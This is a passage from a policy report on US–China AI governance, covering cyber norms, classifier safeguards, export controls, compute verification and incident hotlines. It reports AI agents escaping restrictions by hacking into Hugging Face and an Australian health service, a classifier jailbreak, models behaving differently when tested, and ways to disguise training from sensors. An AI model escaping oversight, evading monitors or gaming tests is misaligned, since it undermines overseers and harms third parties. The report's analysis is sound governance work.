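| Do not corrupt financial data | Very little, since both economies depend on the data | Good |
| Do not attack hospitals | Almost nothing of military value | Good |
| Act against criminal groups | Police time, and any use it makes of the criminals | Mixed |
| Warn each other about flaws | Flaws that its own hackers could use | Good for flaws that attackers already exploit |

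#### Power grids

In June 2021 President Joe Biden gave Russian President Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure, including energy and water, that he said should be off limits to attack. Russia made no matching public commitment, and its hackers attacked Ukraine's grid again in 2022. Xiao suggests that the United States and China agree on protected categories of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled attacks.

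A full ban would fail because both powers already prepare for such attacks. They would have to give up access that took years to obtain, and neither could confirm that the other had done so. A promise not to cause blackouts in peacetime would be much easier to agree on, since both probably want to save these attacks for a war. It would add little to the UN norm, and both sides' hackers would keep their access to the networks. But it might discourage a government from using a small blackout as a warning during a dispute.

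#### Nuclear command systems

Both governments have a strong reason to keep hackers out of the systems that detect a nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. A technician who found an intruder could not easily tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing to disable the system. In a crisis, leaders might launch first because they feared they were about to lose the ability to retaliate.

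Intelligence about a rival's nuclear systems is valuable for the same reason that hacking them is dangerous, so both sides have probably looked for ways in. Some of these systems also have non-nuclear uses. American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles can also detect conventional ones, so China might want to disable them in a war over Taiwan. If a ban on hacking listed the protected systems, a rival could see which ones mattered most. Without a list, countries could dispute which systems the ban covered.

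The United States and China could still declare that they will not disrupt each other's nuclear command systems, without listing those systems or promising not to spy on them. This would go beyond their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which did not cover hacking. Compliance would be hard to check, but the declaration might make the commanders of military hackers more cautious. It would also give AI developers a clear reason to keep autonomous agents away from military networks.

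#### Financial data

Theft can leave a bank's records intact, but if hackers secretly altered them, the bank might no longer know who owned what, and customers of other banks might rush to withdraw their money. In 2017, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed that the G20 countries promise not to corrupt financial data, though the promise would not restrict spying on banks.

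States have shown some restraint in attacking financial systems. The New York Times reported in 2009 that American officials had planned to hack Saddam Hussein's bank accounts and freeze them before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but that the Bush administration held back for fear of wider financial damage. China has similar reasons for caution, since it holds hundreds of billions of dollars of US government debt and exports much of what it makes.

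The restraint is not universal. In June 2025 a hacking group that many analysts link to Israel claimed to have destroyed data at Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank. North Korea, which has little to lose from financial disorder, forged payment orders in Bangladesh. Segal says the United States and China share an interest in protecting global financial networks, but doubts they can easily turn such shared interests into cooperation. A short promise not to corrupt each other's bank records would be a good place to try, because neither country is known to have based its war plans on doing so.

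#### Hospitals

An army gains almost nothing by disabling a civilian hospital, and the laws of war already protect medical services. The United States and China could promise not to attack hospitals and still keep the network access they want for a war. They would have to define the promise carefully, because an attack on the grid can also cut a hospital's power, and a worm aimed at something else can disable its computers.

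Most attacks on hospitals come from criminals who lock the computers and demand a ransom. A promise between governments would do little to stop them unless it also required each government to pursue gangs on its own territory.

#### Criminal groups

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime that began as a Russian initiative. It requires members to criminalise hacking and online fraud, to preserve and share electronic evidence, and to keep a contact available at all hours. China, Russia, Britain and the European Union were among those that signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign there. The convention takes effect 90 days after 40 countries ratify it.

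Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use the convention to demand data about critics and journalists. A country can refuse requests it believes are meant to punish someone for political opinions, but a government sympathetic to the requester can comply. The convention also cannot make a government pursue criminals it finds useful. FireEye described Chinese hacking as a mixture of soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, whose interests sometimes overlap with the state's.

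Cooperation against cybercrime is possible when both governments want it. In January 2022 Russian security officers arrested alleged members of REvil, a ransomware gang, at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended. Under the 2015 accord, American and Chinese officials had also agreed by August 2016 on how to request help with cybercrime and had a working hotline, Segal reports.

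AI companies could help limit some cyberattacks. Before the September 2026 summit, American officials suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post. A Chinese company that had banned a criminal gang could then warn an American one without involving the police. Neither company could be expected to report its own government's hackers, so the arrangement would work mainly against criminals.

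#### Warnings about flaws

The American and Chinese governments both keep some software flaws secret so that their hackers can use them. American agencies have a formal process for deciding which flaws to report to manufacturers and which to keep secret. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and it restricts what researchers can tell foreigners. A duty to share every flaw would fail because both countries' hackers would lose the secret flaws they use.

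In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on computers all over the world. He told the American foundation that maintains it, which released a fix for everyone. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

Governments would lose much less by sharing warnings about flaws that criminals or runaway AI agents were already exploiting, since those flaws would no longer be secret. Xiao proposes that the two countries notify each other about AI vulnerabilities, starting with emergency contacts at the relevant agencies. The AI incident channel they agreed to create in September 2026 could carry such warnings. But as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert,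 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Warnings about software flaws help only if someone fixes the flaws. Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI showed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Volunteers maintain much of the free software that the United States and China both use. The two governments could each pay for more repairs without sharing secrets or waiting for the other to agree.

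## Can limits be set by category and checked without exposing secrets?

Two rivals could accept a limit on AI hacking much more easily if it did not also restrict medicine and ordinary programming. But a single model can now pose all three risks. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws, helps design drugs, and spent more than a week on genetics research with little supervision.

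Developers can't easily train a model in one of these abilities and leave out the others. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The Mythos models beat specialised protein models at this task, although Anthropic had not trained them for it. A government trying to prevent this ability would not have known which part of the training to forbid. It would have had to limit the training or release of the whole model, which would also have limited all its other uses.

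### One model with two levels of access

A company can still separate a model's uses after training by controlling what people can ask it to do. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had blocks on sensitive requests. Claude Mythos 5 had no blocks on cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems could use it.

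The blocks rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Fable passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a block. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a whole class of harmful requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

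Anthropic can lift each block separately. It planned to give some biologists a version without the biology blocks but with the cybersecurity blocks still on. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Fable and Mythos are still one model, and the company vets security teams and life scientists through separate programmes.

Drawing a line within a category is harder, because harmless research can involve dangerous substances. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on snake venom. Fable at first blocked nearly all biology. In August Anthropic narrowed the block, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most of the reduction was in health and educational questions. Fable still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional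 biologists could not use it for their research.

Loss of control fits this method poorly, because the main danger is what an AI system does without anyone asking. The closest equivalent was a limit on requests to help develop advanced language models. At first, Fable gave users who made these requests worse help without telling them. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the limit visible. Such a limit might slow outsiders who want to automate AI research, but an AI company has little reason to apply it to its own researchers.

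Category-based blocks can help keep dangerous tools from terrorists and criminals, but they do not limit what a government does with an unblocked version.

### The American order of June 2026

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

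The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's blocks. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

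On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News (2026) reported.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. The order covered the model itself, whereas earlier rules had dealt with a model's weights or source code. It also counted remote use as an export, although the Commerce Department had said in published opinions since 2009 that using software over the internet was not an export. One of the order's legal grounds concerned military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to every foreigner. The firm reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued.

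The government was worried about hacking, but its order also stopped people from using the models for medicine, business and everything else. The dispute over one bypass then took 18 days to resolve, even though the company was in the government's own country and was willing to share the evidence. This was partly because there was no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting one that would consider how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. American and Chinese officials would face the same questions with less trust and less access to each other's models.

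### Why the blocks fail on open-weight models

Fable's classifiers run on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers. The only remaining protection is what the developer has built into the model, by training it to refuse requests or by removing dangerous knowledge. Scher (2026) judges in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that neither method is yet robust. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.

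Developers can also copy abilities from a hosted model to an open one through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. Anthropic has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude this way, and warns that developers could release the resulting models without safeguards. Fable has a classifier that tries to detect distillation.

### Which safety work could rivals share?

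Rivals would need methods they both trusted before they could check each other's limits, but developing those methods together can help a rival. For example, a joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure could require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. The table shows why Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols less risky subjects for joint work than infrastructure and evaluations.

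| Area | Effect on AI capabilities | Exposed secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Usually little, because they confirm claims that a developer has already made | Details of chips and data-centre security | A hidden flaw that lets a cheat appear honest |
| Shared protocols | Very little, because they record existing knowledge | Little, if they stay general | Little direct risk, though states may push standards that favour their own companies |
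| Shared infrastructure | General tools can speed up other AI work | Details of existing national systems | Tampering, or misuse of shared computers |
| Model evaluations | Methods for getting a model's best performance can improve a rival's models | Sensitive knowledge, especially about hacking | Privileged access to models during joint tests |

Verification methods do well here because they can be limited to a narrow question. A method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model need not reveal how to train a better one. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To guard against hidden flaws, they suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find weaknesses.

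Protocols need even less access. The United States and China could agree on what counts as an AI incident, what a report should contain and who should receive it. They could also agree on standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own security systems secret.

Evaluations are more sensitive because a good test often includes techniques that improve a model's performance. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in jointly testing the systems that supervise AI models, work that is directly relevant to loss of control.

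### What can experts discuss without leaking secrets?

Even unofficial talks can reveal too much. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) look for subjects that American and Chinese experts can discuss safely in such talks. They want to avoid spreading knowledge about how to build more dangerous AI (proliferation) and unintentionally disclosing how advanced a country's AI already is. An expert may reveal a country's progress by explaining which research a company is funding, even without describing any technique. A rival could use this information to find weaknesses, or become bolder if it learned that the other side's AI was less advanced than it had feared.

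Their list of safer subjects includes:

- lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and national regulation
- the ways in which an accident or misuse could become a catastrophe
- "red lines" that no developer should cross
- methods for detecting when an AI system behaves strangely, stopping it from seeking too much influence, or keeping several systems safe when they interact.

The list includes technical details only for tests of abilities that could help a misaligned AI system escape oversight. This suggests that experts can discuss loss of control in more technical detail than biology or hacking, where the test methods are sensitive.

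That advantage has probably shrunk since 2024. OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions by hacking, so a realistic test of whether an agent can escape may now contain attack methods that neither government wants to share. Safety research can also have unexpected uses. Guest and Williams note that research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

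### How to check a limit on computing power

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, and often months. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why this makes computing power convenient to regulate. Outsiders can detect large installations, governments can restrict the supply of chips, and inspectors can count the operations that chips perform.

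A check has two parts. Inspectors must confirm that known data centres are doing what their operators declare, and that nobody is using hidden ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods that could contribute:

- **Chip security features** could keep a record of what each chip does, but each side would have to trust the chips' makers.
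- **Network taps** are devices, vetted by both sides, that record the data passing between chips.
- **Outside sensors**, such as power meters, could show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place.
- **Whistleblowers** could report violations, if governments could protect them.
- **Interviews** with staff could reveal inconsistencies.
- **Intelligence agencies** could look for violations without the other side's consent.

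Inspectors could use a small group of computers that both sides guard. The operator would submit its code and records, and the computers would repeat parts of the declared work. Inspectors would learn whether the results matched without getting a copy of the model. This system would serve the same purpose as the missile sensor in the INF Treaty, but it does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues think cheaters could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The other three methods could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

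#### Recent tests of outside sensors

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether a sensor outside a chip can tell what the chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a chip used in AI data centres. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained 17 AI models, ran them or did unrelated work. A program learned to tell these three activities apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. It could recognise training mainly because the chip's power use changes when it updates a model's weights.

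Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, also tried four ways of disguising training. After they improved the program, it caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, even when it had not seen that disguise before. It caught 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, which would hold back even a cheat who escaped detection.

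Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of the same kind of chip during permitted work and had a program raise an alarm whenever the signal looked different. Without being trained on examples of cheating, the program detected all 188 periods of hidden training in a day-long test, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

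The method depends on the first recording containing only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the program may later miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault. Kimpson also tested the method on only one chip and a very small model, so the result may not carry over to a data centre with thousands of chips.

Sensors can also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and weights. A rival's power meter could therefore be used for spying. One precaution would be to seal the sensor and its computer together and let inspectors see only whether an alarm had sounded.

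Other proposals would monitor the whole data centre instead of each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. This needs fewer devices, and the record could help inspectors check the operator's account of how it used its chips.

Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters built into chips could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

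### Could a state hide a data centre?

Monitoring known data centres achieves little if a government can train its models elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. The paper measures size in H100s, an Nvidia chip slightly older than the H200.

A centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A centre with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

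These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. Researchers have used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after further work. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public estimates suggest.

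Whether hidden centres matter depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Proposed bans on large training runs start at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The time a cheat would need is

**training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)**

The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its maximum.

| Chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
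|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A state would need to hide nearly 100,000 chips to break a limit of 10²⁷ within a year. For a limit of 10²⁵, it could hide the chips in a building that looked like a hotel from above, and for 10²⁴, in a single shipping container.

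Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A limit on the computing power used in training would therefore have to fall over time to prevent the same danger, and would become harder to check as it fell. A ban on research into these methods would be even harder to enforce. Scher cites an estimate that researchers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

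### Why limits on abilities are harder to check

Suppose two governments agree not to release any model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Inspectors know a model exceeds the limit if it gives dangerous help during a test, but if it does not, they may have asked the wrong questions. Scher writes that nobody can currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently.

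To test a model, inspectors would need access to it, and it may be among its owner's most valuable secrets. The owner would also see the test questions, which might be dangerous. Users could add to the model's abilities after the test by training it further or connecting it to better tools. Counting training operations avoids these problems, but the count is a poor measure of what a particular model can do.

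### What would inspectors check for each risk?

The table compares possible limits for the three risks. The entries are judgements, since researchers have studied checks on computing power far more than checks on AI used for biology or hacking.

| Limit | What to observe | Who could check | Secrets at risk | What a check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control:** cap on training | Chips, electricity and network traffic | Foreign inspectors, satellites and spies | Model designs, and military or commercial work | Small hidden centres and existing models |
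| **Loss of control:** isolation of test computers | Test set-ups and incident reports | National testing institutes or auditors | Company security arrangements | Secret military tests |
| **Biology:** blocks on hosted models | Answers to sample requests | Testers with ordinary accounts | Dangerous test questions | Unblocked versions and open-weight models |
| **Biology:** screening of DNA orders | Whether suppliers stop test orders | National regulators or a joint body | Customers' orders | DNA made in private laboratories |
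| **Cyber offence:** ban on AI hacking tools | Software inside hacking units | Realistically, only spies | Most of a state's hacking methods | Nearly everything |
| **Cyber offence:** ban on attacking hospitals | Disabled hospital computers | The victim and outside investigators | How the victim identified the attacker | Access that hackers have not yet used |

In biology, the easier checks do not cover state weapons laboratories, and the Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspecting them either. These checks could still support an agreement aimed at terrorists.

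A cyber attack is easier to observe than the tool used to carry it out, though finding out who was responsible may take months. A ban on the tools would require inspectors to enter the most secret parts of a rival's intelligence services, where they could learn how to defeat its hackers.

A cap on training addresses loss of control better than the other two risks. It could slow the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to control. It would do little about criminals who use cheap open-weight models, or about specialised biological models that take much less computing power to train. It would not stop an existing model from spreading either.

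### The price of an easier check

A cap on computing power is easier to check because it doesn't depend on what a model is for, but for the same reason it would stop a company from training a model for medicine or translation as well as one for hacking. The EU's AI law uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and lets companies train them if they meet extra obligations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, would ban training above a tenth of that amount. It would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips, and might restrict how fast chips can exchange data so that inspectors could tell training from ordinary use. Private data centres would have to accept continuous monitoring.

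A much higher cap would affect fewer companies and be harder to evade, but it would hold back only the largest projects, which are also the ones the United States and China most want to win.

Governments could instead set a limit on the number of operations used to train a model, above which the developer would have to test it for dangerous abilities and fix any serious problems before wide release. Baker and colleagues give a rule of this kind as an example of what inspectors might verify. It could delay a company's project by weeks instead of ending it. Inspectors could confirm that the developer had tested the right model, but the tests cannot prove that a model is safe. Each government would also want to exempt its military models, and a rival could not easily tell whether the exemption covered the most dangerous model.

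## What have the United States and China agreed, and what should come next?

The United States and China have agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have also declared that people should control the use of nuclear weapons and, according to an American official, any major military action. These commitments include no inspections or penalties and do not limit the models that companies in either country may build or release.

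### The first talks, 2023–2024

The two countries first signed a statement on AI risks in November 2023, when they joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. It was agreed at the British summit that also led to the International AI Safety Report. The signatories expressed concern about deliberate misuse of AI and about systems that do not follow human intentions, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration therefore touched on all three risks, but it committed governments to little beyond research and more meetings.

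Two weeks later President Biden and President Xi met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments discussed a second round but had not held it when Biden left office in January 2025.

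Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

The Lima statement required neither side to give up much, because no leader has shown any wish to let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. It doesn't stop armed forces from using AI to detect missiles or to advise a president who has only minutes to decide. A person would formally remain in control even if they approved a retaliatory strike because of a machine's false alarm.

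### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

#### Beijing, May

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish an AI safety protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He said they could discuss this because the United States was "in the lead".

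A country that expects to stay ahead in AI can discuss safety without much fear that its rival will use the talks to catch up, but the rival has less reason to find that lead reassuring.

#### Washington, September

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security during the talks, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

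After Xi's visit to the White House a few days later, each government published its own version of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
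| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Warnings** | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers use "superintelligence" for far more capable AI that does not exist yet, so an "SI incident" could sound like something that has never happened. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government kept using its own.

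The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

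#### Shenzhen, November

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, which he described in several ways in one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

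- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first of these versions would rule out the defences many warships already carry, which fire automatically at incoming missiles. The last would apply only to the decision to begin a large operation, so both armed forces could keep developing drones that choose their own targets once a battle had started.

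The Chinese accounts of the meeting are vaguer. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds that Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation. Neither account mentions military action. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

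The understanding therefore rests on one American official's description of a conversation. It is weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments published. It may still reflect a real shift, since both countries had declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain in February 2026.

Bessent argued that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and he is probably right about the narrowest version. Generals in both countries want to decide for themselves when a war begins, and American policy has required human judgement over the use of force since 2012. The broadest version would affect the rivalry, because an army whose weapons need human approval to fire may lose to one whose weapons do not.

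#### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There is no public sign that the meeting took place. Beijing Daily reported that on 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson would not give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, and referred the question to the department in charge. By 17 November the governments had still not announced a separate date. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the meeting as due that month, in a caption to Abiri's *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026).

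Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have discussed AI there without calling it a formal session. If so, they have not said what they discussed.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and mentioned no plans for AI. The G20 itself is unlikely to act on AI, since the United States is hosting the summit and has asked the group not to govern AI.

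### Which of the three risks do these commitments cover?

The table gives a judgement of how far each step reaches. Much depends on words that the governments have not defined.

| | Loss of control | Biological uplift | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva talks, May 2024** | Not named publicly | Not named publicly | Not named publicly |
| **Lima statement, November 2024** | Only for the decision to use nuclear weapons | Omitted | Omitted |
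| **Plan for talks, May 2026** | Not mentioned | Implied by the aim of keeping models from non-state actors | Implied by the same aim |
| **Dialogue and channel, September 2026** | Covered if an escape counts as an "incident" | Open to discussion as a "risk" | Covered if an AI-assisted attack counts as an "incident" |
| **Military understanding, November 2026** | Only for major military action | Omitted | Covered only if a cyberattack counts as major military action |

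Loss of control is the risk that comes up most often, in general promises about human control. Those promises are mostly about weapons, but the agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 belonged to a commercial company and a government testing institute.

The two governments have not mentioned biological weapons in any of these steps. This is surprising, because both fear terrorists with such weapons and would give up little by requiring DNA screening. American suspicions about the origin of COVID-19 and Chinese suspicions about Fort Detrick may make the subject awkward. It may also have received less attention because the incidents that alarmed officials in 2026 all involved hacking.

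### What counts as an incident?

The September agreement does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

In September, the United States proposed alerts about threats to national security. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Will the China-US AI Dialogue in November Discuss?* (2026), an article from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, describes a different idea. Its author spoke to people involved in the negotiations and expected the two sides to work on reporting cases in which a model gets out of control or escapes.

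The two definitions would cover different events. The table applies them to several cases, two of them real.

| Event | A threat to national security? | A loss of control or an escape? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Arguable | Yes |
| An OpenAI model enters non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service | Probably not | Yes |
| Criminals use AI agents to shut down several hospitals | Yes, if the damage is large | No, because people directed the attack |
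| A company learns that a user got serious help with a biological weapon | Yes | No |
| Agents escape inside a secret military laboratory, and staff stop them | Yes | Yes |

A channel that used only the second definition would leave out most misuse by criminals and terrorists. One that used only the first might miss small escapes, which are useful warnings because they happen before anyone suffers serious harm. The case in the last row meets both definitions, but a government would be very reluctant to report it.

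The Australian case happened in June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. Australia would not be part of a channel between Washington and Beijing, so a similar accident could harm a third country without triggering an alert to it.

A list of examples might be easier to agree on than a definition. Officials could list the past accidents they would have wanted to hear about. Yuyuan Tantian's article also calls for deadlines, rules on what information to share, and consequences for governments that fail to report. The first two seem achievable, but penalties are much less likely because each government would have to accept the other's judgement that it had hidden something.

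### Lessons from earlier hotlines

People often compare the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The two superpowers set up that line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which important messages had taken hours to arrive. Despite the name, the line carried written messages between teleprinters, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the danger of mistranslation.

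A separate agreement in 1971 set rules for when the United States and the Soviet Union had to contact each other, which the hotline had lacked. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and lead to war, and had to report signs of interference with its missile warning systems. The country whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open permanent centres where staff could exchange such messages at any hour. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents too.

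Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such a line would not yet be useful for AI. According to EconoTimes, he thinks the United States and China still need shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a technical accident could look like an attack.

The United States and China already have hotlines, but these have failed when relations were bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call. Refusing a call from a senior politician is an easy political gesture. A duty office that passes on technical warnings would be less visible, so leaders would gain less by cutting it off.

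The channel should also let the victim of an incident ask questions. For several days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible, so a duty to report its own accidents would have produced no message in that time. If victims could ask, a Chinese power company that found unfamiliar agents in its network could send a description through Beijing, and American officials could ask AI companies whether the agents were theirs.

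A warning could give the time, the addresses the agents used, the kinds of systems they attacked and whether anyone had stopped them, without revealing how the model works. But a government can't pass on what its companies haven't reported. A California law signed in 2025 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is far too long for a channel meant to prevent retaliation.

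A government could also abuse the channel by presenting a deliberate attack as an accident. The duty in the 1971 agreement to make the weapon harmless suggests a partial remedy. If a government says that runaway agents belong to one of its companies, it should be able to stop them quickly and help the victim remove them. A claimed accident would not be convincing if it continued for days after the warning or affected only military targets.

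### What do American and Chinese documents have in common?

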